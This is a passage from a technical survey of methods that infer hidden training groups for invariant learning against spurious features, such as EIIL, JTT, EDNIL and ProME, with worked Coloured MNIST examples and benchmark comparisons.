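The model returns to its starting predictor, 0.7 times the colour, so round three repeats round one. At test, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, accuracy is 75% after every odd round and 10% after every even one. Choosing a round by accuracy on held-out images from the training mixture would wrongly favour an even round, because the colour predictor gets 85% of those images right and the shape predictor 75%.

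The cycle is not just a result of taking turns. Consider the min-max objective itself, with $C(q)$ as the penalty, and compare a predictor that outputs $k$ times the colour with one that outputs $k$ times the shape, for any $k$ between 0 and 1:

| | Average loss | Penalty on the worst partition |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ times colour | $\tfrac12(k^2 - 1.4k + 1)$ | $k - 0.7k^2$ |
| $k$ times shape | $\tfrac12(k^2 - k + 1)$ | $k - 0.5k^2$ |

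The colour predictor is better in both columns, so a predictor based on shape alone doesn't solve the min-max problem for any value of $\lambda$. With an unrestricted search, then, EIIL succeeds on Coloured MNIST because it starts from a model that uses colour and stops after one round, not because it solves the min-max problem.

An algorithm could instead keep every past partition and require the model to be invariant on all of them. This ends the cycle, but leaves the model no useful feature to learn. A feature that reveals the colour breaks the invariance rule on the first partition, and one that reveals the shape breaks it on the second. Apart from a constant, the only feature that satisfies the rule on both is whether colour and shape match. That feature is useless for prediction, because the two labels are equally common whether or not they match. The IRMv1 penalty also rules out any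 useful model, since it is zero on all four groups only if the model outputs zero for every image.

With a finite $\lambda$ the model doesn't collapse completely. If the feature step sums the losses of the four groups with no penalty, the best predictor is 0.25 times the shape plus 0.35 times the colour. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights shrink to about 0.22 for shape and 0.24 for colour. In both cases the prediction still follows the colour whenever colour and shape conflict, so test accuracy is 10%.

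### Three ways to prevent the reversal

The most reliable remedy is to limit what the partition may depend on. If the search may only use the original group each image came from, every partition leaves shape 75% reliable in both groups, so the search cannot make shape look unstable. However, the contrast is weaker. The colour predictor's score on such a partition is at most 0.07, compared with 0.357 for the free search, so $\lambda$ has to be large again. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, restricts its partition in this way, using auxiliary variables.

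Limiting the number of rounds is simpler, but it keeps EIIL's assumption that ERM has learned the spurious feature. If ERM has learned shape instead, the model relies on colour after one round and on shape again after two.

Weakening the penalty avoids the collapse to a constant output, but it doesn't determine which feature the model uses. As the blend above shows, the model can still rely mainly on the feature that is stronger in training.

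### Four published versions

*Adversarial Invariant Learning* (AIL; Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to the plain loop. It repeatedly constructs the worst-case split for the current model, then trains the model on that split with a method such as IRM. The split is differentiable, so gradients can adjust it. Ye and colleagues tested AIL on Coloured MNIST and on sentences with positive or negative sentiment, in which punctuation is the spurious feature. AIL achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on Coloured MNIST among methods without group labels, and was also robust when an attacker had corrupted the training data.

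IP-IRM (iterative partition-based IRM), from Wang and colleagues, is a version for learning without labels. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, and different images dissimilar ones. At the start, all the images are in one group, so the first feature step is ordinary contrastive learning. After that, the partition step looks for the two groups that maximise

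$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\Big[L_k(\Phi) + \lambda_2 \big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1} L_k(\Phi, w)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $L_k$ is the contrastive loss within group $k$ and the dummy multiplier $w$ scales all the similarity scores. EIIL's search, by contrast, uses only the gradient and leaves out the loss. The feature step minimises the same kind of sum, with its own weight $\lambda_1$, over every partition in the collection $\mathcal P$ found so far:

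$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{q \in \mathcal P}\ \sum_{k=1}^{2}\Big[L_{q,k}(\Phi) + \lambda_1 \big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1} L_{q,k}(\Phi, w)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The main test was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Wang and colleagues froze the learned features and trained a linear classifier on them. It reached 73.99% accuracy, a modest gain over the 72.18% reached by the same contrastive method without partitions. Both runs used extra training images made by blending pairs of photographs. A network that learned directly from the labels reached 74.19% with such images and 73.72% without them. On NICO, a set of animal photographs in which the background is correlated with the species during training, the method gained between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on which contrastive method it extended.

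Keeping every partition seems to risk the collapse in the 10,000-image example. Wang and colleagues displayed the partitions that IP-IRM found for red and green images of the digits 0 and 1. The first separated the two colours, and later ones separated other properties, including the slant of the handwriting. Wang and colleagues report that the search also finds the digit, so an unrestricted search does eventually find useful features in practice.

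The result is less harmful here because there is no label that each feature has to predict consistently. The contrastive loss only requires the features to distinguish images from one another. According to the paper's theory, colour, digit and slant end up in separate parts of the feature vector, and a later classifier can then use the parts it needs. The proof assumes that there is a finite set of such properties and that changing one of them always turns one image into another valid image. Real photographs satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

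CaaM (causal attention module), from a paper with the same first author, does use labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, split the features of an image into two branches. If an attention map gives some part of the features the weight 0.8 in one branch, the other branch gives it 0.2. The first branch is supposed to hold the object, and the second the context, such as the background. Write $c$ for the features of the object branch and $s$ for those of the context branch. The partition step is

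$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{IL}\big(h,\, s,\, q(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{IL}$ is the sum of the group losses and invariance penalties, $h$ is a classifier that sees only the context branch, and $\theta$ holds the probability of each image belonging to each group. The feature step combines three terms. An ordinary loss on both branches together ensures that the network as a whole still fits the labels, an invariant loss on $c$ uses the current partition, and an ordinary loss on $s$ trains the context classifier $h$ for the next partition step. At test, only the object branch makes the prediction.

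This design addresses the reversal by keeping what the object branch learns, such as the shape of a bird, out of the partition step. This works as long as the two branches hold different features, which the training encourages but cannot guarantee. If the shape leaked into the context branch, the search would use it to partition the data.

Wang and colleagues tested CaaM on ten kinds of animal from NICO. For each animal, seven contexts appeared in training in very unequal numbers, and three more appeared only at test:

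| Method (convolutional network) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 42.46% |
| IRM with human-made groups | 41.46% |
| CaaM with random partitions | 43.38% |
| CaaM with human-made groups | 45.77% |
| CaaM with inferred partitions | 46.62% |

The comparison between inferred and random partitions is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the partition step, which is about 3.2 points. The inferred groups also did slightly better than the human-made ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a person sorting by context puts all the birds in the sky in one group, where they all have open wings, so wings look like part of the context and the model learns to ignore them. Later partitions in CaaM put birds with open wings in every group. With a transformer in place of the convolutional network, the gain over the baseline was smaller (37.61% against 35.62%).

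Repeated environment inference (Mishra and Liu) uses EIIL's partition step but trains an invariant model only once, with IRM, after the last round. Each round trains a new ERM model on the larger of the two inferred groups and uses it as the next reference model. The larger group contains mostly examples where the spurious feature predicts the label correctly, so each new reference model should rely on that feature more heavily and split the data more cleanly. Because the invariant model is never used to partition the data, repeating the partition step cannot make it discard what it has learned.

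Mishra and Liu tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, where about 98.5% of the training digits had the background that went with their class. Over the rounds, the reference model's accuracy on the smaller group fell and the share of mismatched images in that group rose, as the method requires. Performance usually levelled off within nine rounds. The method beat EIIL substantially on these images but only slightly on Coloured MNIST, where the first ERM model already relies almost entirely on colour.

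In the simplest version of a simulated regression problem, the test error was 17.67 for EIIL and 10.77 for the repeated procedure, averaged over three runs. ERM scored 16.39, and IRM with the true groups scored 5.50. The repeated procedure had a lower test error than EIIL in all eight versions of the problem. In one version, however, it had a lower test error than ERM even though its estimates were further from the true causal coefficients (an error of 0.49 against 0.44), so a lower test error doesn't mean that it found the right features.

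The method also needs its first reference model to be strongly biased. When Mishra and Liu increased the share of mismatched backgrounds to between 10% and 20%, ERM beat every other method. The first reference model had already learned much about the digits, and further rounds of alternation could not undo that.

Three of the methods compare as follows:

| | Partition step examines | What the next round inherits |
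|---|---|---|
| IP-IRM | All the features of the current model | The model's weights and the past partitions |
| CaaM | The context branch only | The model's weights, but not the past partitions |
| Repeated environment inference | An ERM model trained on the larger group | The larger group |

### Making the loop train stably

The partition step needs a partly trained model. If an untrained network outputs values close to zero, every $d_i$ is also close to zero, and the search has no signal for dividing the examples. All the methods above therefore begin with a warm-up of ordinary training. CaaM trains a network with no invariance penalty and uses it to make the first partition, while IP-IRM's warm-up is its opening round with a single group. As with EIIL's reference model, the warm-up must end before the network memorises the training set.

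There are reasons to use different penalties in the two steps. V-REx, whose penalty is the variance of the group losses, suits the partition step because it needs only one loss value per example. For the colour predictor in the 10,000-image example, splitting by colour agreement gives losses of 0.045 and 1.445, a variance of 0.49. Splitting by label gives 0.255 in both groups, a variance of zero, so the search would avoid that split. V-REx also still works to some degree after the network has memorised the data, because rare examples often have slightly higher losses even when all the losses are small. However, a few images with extreme losses, such as mislabelled ones, can produce the largest variance, so the search needs a minimum group size.

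IRMv1 suits the feature step better than V-REx because a partition based on losses often puts the harder images together, and V-REx works badly when groups differ in difficulty. Suppose some digits are so blurred that the model can only output 0 for them, with a loss of 0.5, and it uses shape to classify the clear ones, with a loss of 0.375. If 80% of one group is blurred and 20% of the other, the group losses are 0.475 and 0.4. V-REx penalises this difference, but IRMv1 adds no penalty because its gradient is zero in both groups.

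This division of labour follows from the formulas, though there is little published evidence for it. CaaM does use different penalties in its two steps, but it uses the IRMv1 gradient to find the partition. To learn the features, it trains a separate classifier for each group and penalises the variance of the weights across these classifiers.

In practice, a network that takes small steps won't jump between colour and shape as the exact calculation does, but it can drift back and forth as the partition changes. Most implementations therefore change the partition rarely. IP-IRM updates it every 30 or 50 epochs, each time starting the search from random values. Carrying the model's weights over between rounds also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of CaaM in each round, its test accuracy on NICO fell from 46.62% to 44.46%.

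Keeping old partitions also reduces oscillation but takes more computing time. In the longest IP-IRM runs, which blended images within each group, training time grew in proportion to the number of partitions, so Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent.

The opposite danger is collapse, in which too strong a penalty leaves the model with weak features, as in the 10,000-image example. IP-IRM worked best with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and its accuracy dropped sharply at $\lambda_1 = 1$. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty forcing the similarity scores toward a fixed baseline at the expense of the contrastive loss.

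### Does repetition help?

Creager and colleagues tried an alternating version when they developed EIIL. They updated the model and the partition in turn, as in the training of generative adversarial networks, and found no empirical benefit. They also pointed out the conceptual difficulty of keeping the model invariant on all the partitions found along the way. They mention this in a footnote without accuracy figures, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested the alternating version.

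The papers that report gains mostly don't contradict them. The experiments in the CaaM paper show that a learned partition beats a random one and that keeping the weights beats resetting them, but they don't compare one round with many. The main results for IP-IRM compare it with contrastive learning without partitions. On one image set, the accuracy of IP-IRM kept rising after the plain method had begun to stall, which hints that repeated rounds help, but a single well-chosen partition might have produced much of the same gain.

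AIL is the hardest case to reconcile with the footnote, since it repeats the search on the current model and has strong reported results on Coloured MNIST. But EIIL also does well on that dataset with one round, so beating ERM there is little evidence that the later rounds help. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), whose method also alternates between finding groups and learning invariant features, reports beating IRM on Coloured MNIST even though IRM had the true group labels. EIIL also did that with a single round, so this result is little evidence for the later rounds either.

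The clearest evidence that repetition helps comes from Mishra and Liu, who compared one round with several using the same partition step. However, they repeated only the search for a biased reference model, and did not train the invariant model against a new partition each time. Creager and colleagues' negative result is about repeating that training, and the 10,000-image example gives a reason to expect that result.

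## Other ways to infer the groups

EIIL and the alternating methods search for the partition on which the current model looks least consistent. Other methods use a signal that is easier to compute, such as an image's appearance, which examples a model gets wrong, or which of several small models fits an example best. Each signal depends on an assumption about how spurious features show up in the data, and the 10,000-image example shows where several of these assumptions fail.

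### Clustering images that look alike

Matsuura and Harada (2019), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, assumed that hidden groups differ in visual style, as photographs differ from sketches. Their method repeats four steps in every pass through the data:

1. Describe the style of each image by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's lower layers.
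2. Sort the images into a chosen number of clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point with its nearest cluster centre.
3. Renumber the clusters to agree as far as possible with those of the previous pass, so that group names don't jump around.
4. Train the network to classify the images while hiding the cluster from a discriminator, as in domain-adversarial training.

They tested it on PACS, which shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model trains on three of the styles, mixed together, and is tested on the fourth. Using two clusters, a ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of 81.8%, against 78.7% for ordinary training. With a smaller network (AlexNet), the clusters gave about the same accuracy as the human style labels (74.4% and 74.1%). Clustering the raw outputs of a lower layer instead of the style statistics gave 72.5%, almost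 the same as ordinary training (72.3%). On VLCS, which contains only photographs, the gain was at most half a percentage point.

Style is a good signal on PACS because every kind of object appears in every style. Clustering works much less well when style predicts the label. Suppose it splits the 10,000 images into red and green. Of the red images, 85% have label 1, and 67.5% have the shape associated with label 1, compared with 32.5% of the green images. Shape therefore partly predicts the cluster, so the discriminator's penalty discourages features that encode shape as well as those that encode color.

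Switching to IRMv1 doesn't help. Invariance can only be checked for colour values that appear in both clusters, and none do, because colour is constant within each cluster. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for both the colour predictor and the shape predictor, and the model keeps using colour because the colour predictor has the lower loss.

Clustering within each class solves this problem. GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) clusters an ERM model's features within each label to estimate hidden subclasses, then runs GroupDRO on them. If the clusters within each label are again red and green, the colour predictor has a loss of 1.445 on two of the four groups, while the shape predictor has a loss of about 0.375 on all four, so GroupDRO learns the shape predictor.

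GEORGE assumes that the subclasses are separated in the ERM features, which seems to hold better for some datasets than for others. Garg and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 76.4% on a five-class Coloured MNIST, close to the 78.5% of GroupDRO with the true groups. On the CelebA hair-colour task, GEORGE reached only 53.7%, while GroupDRO reached 89.3%.

### Clustering examples that follow the same rule

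Liu, Hu and colleagues published heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) in 2021. It clusters examples by how their label depends on their features. Huang and colleagues describe it as a mixture model in which each cluster has its own function from features to label. The method alternates between estimating which function produced each example and refitting the functions. HRM also alternates this clustering with invariant learning, so that each can improve the other.

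On the 10,000 images, one cluster's function could predict label 1 for red images and the other's could predict label 0. The clusters would then split the images by whether colour agrees with the label, and each function would fit its cluster perfectly. But two functions of shape, one the reverse of the other, would also fit their clusters perfectly, so the clustering signal alone doesn't determine which partition to use.

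HRM works on raw input features, which rules out most image and text tasks. The kernelised version removes this limit but needs a lot of computation, and its results vary widely between runs. On a Coloured MNIST with 20% label noise, Huang and colleagues measured a worst-case accuracy of 58.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

Their own method, EDNIL, replaces the clusters with a neural network that has one output head per group. The probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$ depends on how well each head predicts its label:

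$$P(g \mid x_i, y_i) = \frac{\exp(-\ell_{i,g}/\tau)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(-\ell_{i,g'}/\tau)},$$

where $\ell_{i,g}$ is the loss of head $g$ on the example and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharp the assignment is. Suppose that one head outputs 0.7 times the colour and another outputs −0.7 times the colour. An image whose colour agrees with its label has losses of 0.045 and 1.445. It joins the first head's group with probability 0.80 if $\tau = 1$ and 0.996 if $\tau = 0.25$.

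The training objective for this network has three terms. The first strengthens the link between each example and its best head, which separates the groups. The second keeps the groups independent of the label; without it, the method falls back to splitting the data by label. The third is the variance of the invariant model's loss across the groups.

This variance term counteracts the reversal that makes the plain alternating loop fail. Once the invariant model uses shape, its loss on the colour partition is 0.375 in both groups, so the variance is zero. On the partition by shape agreement, the losses are 0.125 and 1.125, and the variance is about 0.19. The term therefore discourages the next partition from splitting on the feature the invariant model uses. In the census experiment, removing the term lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%. The term helps only if the model has already found the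 invariant feature, because if the model used colour, the term would discourage splitting on colour instead.

Huang and colleagues compared EDNIL with IRM trained on a near-ideal partition, which they built using the spurious feature. The table shows accuracy on the hardest test set or group:

| Task | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM with near-ideal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, correlation reversed | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
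| Coloured MNIST, 20% label noise | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

Huang and colleagues tuned every method on validation data drawn from the same mixture as the training data, so EDNIL needed no group labels. It was also much less sensitive than EIIL to how long the initial ERM model had trained. The gain was small on SNLI, where the spurious feature is word patterns in the second sentence that give away the answer. Even near-ideal groups added only 4.3 points there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot capture biases outside the data-generating process they assume.

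### Minimising over the partition

HRM and EDNIL assign each example to the group whose model predicts it best, whereas EIIL looks for the partition that maximises a model's invariance penalty. The two aims are related. For example, the penalty of Lin and colleagues compares the shared classifier with one fitted to each group. If the shared model is fixed and each group is weighted by its size, the shared model's total loss is the same for every partition, so maximising the penalty is the same as minimising the losses of the group-specific classifiers. The methods differ in the next step, where adversarial methods train one model to remove the difference between the groups.

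A method can also keep the difference. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, applied cooperative assignment to physical systems that change over time, such as populations of predators and prey. Each training example is a trajectory, a record of how one system evolved, and the groups follow the same type of equation with different constants. The model has parameters $\theta$ that all groups share and parameters $\phi_g$ for each group. Their method, DynaInfer, assigns trajectory $i$ to the group

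$$\hat g_i = \arg\min_{g} \int \Big\| \frac{dx^i_t}{dt} - h(x^i_t;\theta,\phi_g) \Big\|^2 dt,$$

where $h$ is the network's prediction of how fast the state $x$ is changing. It then refits $\theta$ and all the $\phi_g$, and repeats. As in k-means, neither step can raise the total training loss if the refit finds the best parameters, so the loop settles down where an adversarial loop may cycle.

On the predator-prey data, the mean squared test error with one of three base models was 0.074 when all trajectories were in one group, 0.000079 with DynaInfer and 0.000070 with the true groups. On a simulated chemical reaction, DynaInfer had a lower error than the model with the true groups (0.000041 against 0.000134). DynaInfer performed best when the assumed number of groups matched the true number, and assuming too many made it only slightly worse. The only other methods compared that did not use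 group labels were naive baselines, such as random assignment.

This success doesn't carry over directly to spurious features. The groups in these experiments follow different laws, and accurate prediction requires identifying which one applies. At test time, DynaInfer infers the group from the beginning of the trajectory. A photograph of a bird has no comparable opening segment that could be used to infer whether the background is misleading.

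### Groups made from a model's mistakes

EIIL's search tends to separate a biased model's mistakes from its correct predictions. Two widely used methods use these mistakes directly, without an invariance penalty.

Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues (2020), trains two networks side by side. One uses a loss that favours easy examples, so that it becomes deliberately biased. The other weights each example by

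$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x) + \ell_{\text{debiased}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a typical image and 0.05 on a rare one, while the other network gives 0.7 on both. With cross-entropy loss, the weights are about 0.13 and 0.89. The weights form a soft grouping that changes throughout training.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), first trains an ERM model with early stopping and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a new model, counting each of those examples $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

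The result depends heavily on $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. In the 10,000-image example, counting each of the colour model's 1,500 errors 5.7 times makes colour uninformative, because the errors then count about as much as the 8,500 images it classifies correctly. When colour and shape conflict, the best combination of the two follows shape only if $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is between about 1.9 and 17. With a smaller value, the model still follows colour, and with a larger one it learns the reverse of the original colour rule, which is just as spurious. JTT chooses such settings using validation data with group labels.

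Like EIIL, both methods assume that the first model relies on the feature to be discarded. This assumption fits undersampled MNIST poorly, because the difficulty there is a rare digit, not a misleading cue. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 when most of the 8s are missing from training. Garg and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on this task was 92.2%, slightly below ERM's 93.9%. JTT also had a lower overall score than ERM on skin-lesion images (0.892 against 0.957, where 1 means that every malignant image is ranked above every benign one).

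### Wrong labels in the high-loss group

A high-loss group also collects mislabelled examples. If someone labels a landbird in a forest "waterbird" by mistake, a model that relies on the background correctly predicts "landbird", but the prediction counts as an error. The error alone can't distinguish this example from a real waterbird in a forest.

The effect can be large because rare examples are few and typical ones are many. Garg and colleagues derived the share of rare examples among a model's errors:

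$$P(\text{rare} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of training examples where the spurious feature matches the label, and $\epsilon$ is how often the model's prediction disagrees with the spurious feature. With $\rho = 0.95$, as on Waterbirds, and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the share is 72%.

The same formula can describe label noise if the model follows the spurious feature exactly and $\epsilon$ is the probability that a label is wrong. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, the background model's errors would include about 228 correctly labelled images with mismatched backgrounds and 228 mislabelled images with matching ones. Half of the "rare" group would be mislabelled images, and JTT or GroupDRO would give them extra weight.

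The weights of Learning from Failure only partly protect against flipped labels. If a typical image has a flipped label, and the biased network gives that label a probability of 0.05 while the other network gives it 0.3, the image's weight is 0.71. That is much closer to the 0.89 of a real counterexample than to the 0.13 of a typical image with a correct label.

These methods can still work on Coloured MNIST because its colours depend on the labels after flipping, which spreads the label noise evenly across the two groups. Labelling errors in real datasets usually aren't linked to the background in this way.

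### Keeping the mistakes as branches of a model

The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues (June 2026) builds a partition based on the network's mistakes into the classifier itself. The network first learns the ordinary classes. Each class then splits into an "easy" branch, for training examples the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network trains again to predict both class and branch, and another split may follow. At test time, the branch with the highest output gives the predicted class and shows whether the image resembled the easy or the hard examples.

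The tree needs no group labels, even for tuning. Its depth is chosen by treating its branches as groups and checking accuracy on the worst one. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The hard landbird branch contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the easy branch contained 92.3% of the landbirds on land.

The resulting groups may be less clean than these rates suggest. If the rates hold for the training images, the hard branch receives 151 of the 184 landbirds on water. If it also receives the remaining 7.7% of landbirds on land, another 269 images, only 36% of the branch would be landbirds on water. The classifier can tolerate this mixing because the hard branch only has to provide a second way of recognising a landbird.

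### Groups that ignore the label

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Decorr*, argue against any use of the label to infer groups when labels are noisy. In data such as household incomes, two people with identical features can have different outcomes by chance, and a method that splits by label or by error puts them in different groups. The groups then differ in expected label for a reason unrelated to any spurious feature.

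Decorr instead looks for subsets in which the features are as uncorrelated with one another as possible. It gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0.1 and 1, and minimises

$$\| R_w - I \|^2 + \lambda \Big( \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i - \frac{1}{k} \Big)^2.$$

$R_w$ is the weighted correlation matrix of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix, which is the correlation matrix of uncorrelated features, and $k$ is the number of groups. The second term keeps each group to about an equal share of the data. Each example joins the new group with probability $w_i$, and the procedure repeats on the remaining examples. IRM or V-REx then trains a model on the groups.

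Partitioning on the inputs alone is limited because the group adds no information about the label once the whole input $x$ is known. A model that uses every feature optimally therefore already satisfies the invariance rule. In the 10,000 images, colour matches shape in 6,750. Decorr could form a group of 5,000 in which they match in half the images. Colour would then agree with the label in 80% of that group and 90% of the rest, while shape would agree in about 65% and 85%, so shape would look less stable than colour.

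Decorr therefore suits a different problem, in which the relation between the full input and the label stays the same and a simple model confuses correlated features. Liao and colleagues simulated this with a linear model that has to predict an outcome that also depends on a product of three features, using a biased selection of examples that makes an irrelevant feature look useful. ERM had a test error of 2.24, while IRM had 2.36 with random groups, 2.34 with k-means groups and 1.85 with Decorr groups. With a different nonlinear term, however, Decorr and random groups tied at 2.12 under IRM, and k-means did slightly better (2.00). Decorr did best in that version when V-REx replaced IRM.

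Splitting a dataset into more hard groups also leaves fewer examples in each. *Coping with Change* (2023), which studies the recognition of closely related categories, found that Decorr's accuracy fell from 90.8% with two groups to 90.2% with six, while the paper's own method stayed at about 90.9%. The paper suggests that IRM struggles to learn invariant features when each group has few images.

### Changing the images instead of dividing them

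*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (October 2025) does not partition the data. Its groups are transformed copies of the data, such as images rotated by a certain angle, and it learns how often to use each transformation. If $\gamma$ is the setting of the transformation and $\Pi$ is the learned distribution over settings, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi}\,[R_\gamma(\Phi)] + \eta\,P(\Phi,\Pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

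$P$ can be the IRMv1 penalty or one of several others, and the last term keeps $\Pi$ close to a starting distribution $\Pi_0$. Training minimises this objective over both the model and $\Pi$, so here too the grouping is cooperative rather than adversarial.

With the IRMv1 penalty, the method reached 72.3% accuracy on Coloured MNIST, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the usual groups. IRM with hand-picked groups, whose colour-swap probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8, did about as well (72.2%). But the transformation in this experiment changes the link between colour and label, and a user can choose it only by knowing that colour is spurious.

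The result on rotated digits has a similar weakness. The method scored 94.2% and IRM scored 65.8%, but IRM trained on two rotations, while the method learned to use all of them about equally, including those in the test. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-18, the GroupDRO version had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% with or without the learned distribution. With the larger ResNet-50, the gain was 1.8 points over a published GroupDRO figure.

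### Prototype margins and a refitted last layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, derive the groups from the model that they are training instead of from a separate reference model. After a short warm-up, ProME computes a prototype $\mu_c$ for each class, which is the average feature vector of its training examples, scaled to length 1. The margin of an example is

$$s(x,y) = \cos(\Phi(x),\mu_y) - \cos(\Phi(x),\mu_{y'}),$$

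where $y'$ is the other class. A low margin means that the example barely resembles its own class, or resembles the other one more. ProME puts the half of the data with the lowest margins in one group and the other half in the second, then trains with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties together. The standard version keeps this partition fixed from then on.

Splitting at the median avoids tiny groups but gives a weak contrast. Even if all 240 mismatched Waterbirds images land in the low-margin half, the background still matches the bird in 90% of that half, compared with 100% of the other.

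The second stage matters more. ProME freezes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each on validation images with group labels, giving every group equal weight, and keeps the best. This follows deep feature reweighting (DFR), an earlier method that refits the last layer of an ERM network in the same way. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after refitting was:

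| Variant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Losses instead of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Margins from a separate reference model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The choice of partition and the penalty change accuracy by up to 12 points before the last layer is refitted. After refitting, the difference is about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Refitting on validation data gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for refitting on group-balanced training data. Most of the performance on Waterbirds therefore comes from the labelled validation images, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer one way of inferring groups over another.

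### Where EIIL and the older methods stand

The two comparison tables published in 2026, by Garg and colleagues and by Wang, Li and colleagues, mostly collect figures from earlier papers. Where both give a worst-group accuracy, the ProME paper's figure comes first:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Online comments | Five-class Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 / 63.3 | 46.9 / 40.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
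| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 53.7 | – | 76.4 |
| XRM, then GroupDRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | – |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0 | 86.1 | – | 72.9 |
| EIIL | Validation, for tuning | 78.7 / 87.3 | 83.3 / 81.3 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7 / 86.7 | 81.1 / 81.1 | 69.3 | 74.5 |
| DFR | Validation, for fitting | 92.9 / 92.1 | 88.3 / 86.9 | 70.1 | – |
| ProME | Validation, for fitting | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | – |
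| GroupDRO | Training | 91.4 / 90.7 | 88.9 / 89.3 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

EIIL scores 8 points below JTT on Waterbirds in one table and 0.6 above it in the other, so it is unclear which method is better. EIIL's results also vary widely between runs on the five-class Coloured MNIST, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Both methods are well ahead of ERM on every benchmark in the table. If EIIL's lower Waterbirds figure is correct, then on the two photograph datasets both now trail methods that use no group labels at all. XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and groups examples by the confident mistakes each network makes on the half it has not seen, so memorisation hides fewer of the rare examples.

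ProME beats DFR, which uses the same labels, by 0.2 points on Waterbirds. Its lead on the online comments is larger, at 8.6 points, but the results being compared come from different training protocols. Four ProME variants differed by only 0.34 points on that dataset after refitting, so the inferred partition is unlikely to be the main cause of the larger lead.

The methods differ as follows in their signal and in the group labels they need:

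| Method | Signal for the groups | Groups change during training? | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Invariance penalty of a reference model | No | None to train; validation for reliable tuning |
| Matsuura and Harada | Visual style | Yes, every pass | None |
| GEORGE | Clusters of ERM features | No | None |
| HRM | Rule linking features to label | Yes | None |
| Learning from Failure | Loss of a biased network | Yes, as weights | None to train |
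| JTT | Errors of an early-stopped model | No | Validation, for tuning |
| EDNIL | Which head predicts the label best | Yes | None |
| Decorr | Low correlation between features | No | None |
| Adaptive environment discovery | Learned mix of chosen transformations | Yes | None, but the user picks the transformations |
| DynaInfer | Which group's network predicts the trajectory best | Yes | None to train; known groups when adapting to new systems |
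| Neural classification tree | Correct or wrong prediction | Yes, at each split | None |
| ProME | Similarity to class prototypes | No, in the standard version | Validation, for fitting and selection |

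## When the data can and cannot reveal the right partition

Every method for inferring groups relies on an assumption about which features are spurious. In EIIL, for example, the assumption is that they are the features ERM learns first. Lin and colleagues proved that some such assumption is necessary, because the same inputs and labels can come from processes with different invariant features. They also worked out what extra information is enough to identify the invariant features.

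### Two explanations for one dataset

The argument uses a two-bit version of Coloured MNIST. In the original process, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one group and 90% in the other, which averages to 85% in an equal mixture. In the mirrored process, colour is invariant and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both groups, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one group and 70% in the other, which averages to 75% in an equal mixture.

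Once the label is known, shape and colour are independent in every group. Multiplying the agreement rates therefore gives the probability of each combination:

| Features that agree with the label | Original, group 1 | Original, group 2 | Mirrored, group 1 | Mirrored, group 2 | Mixture, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
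| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

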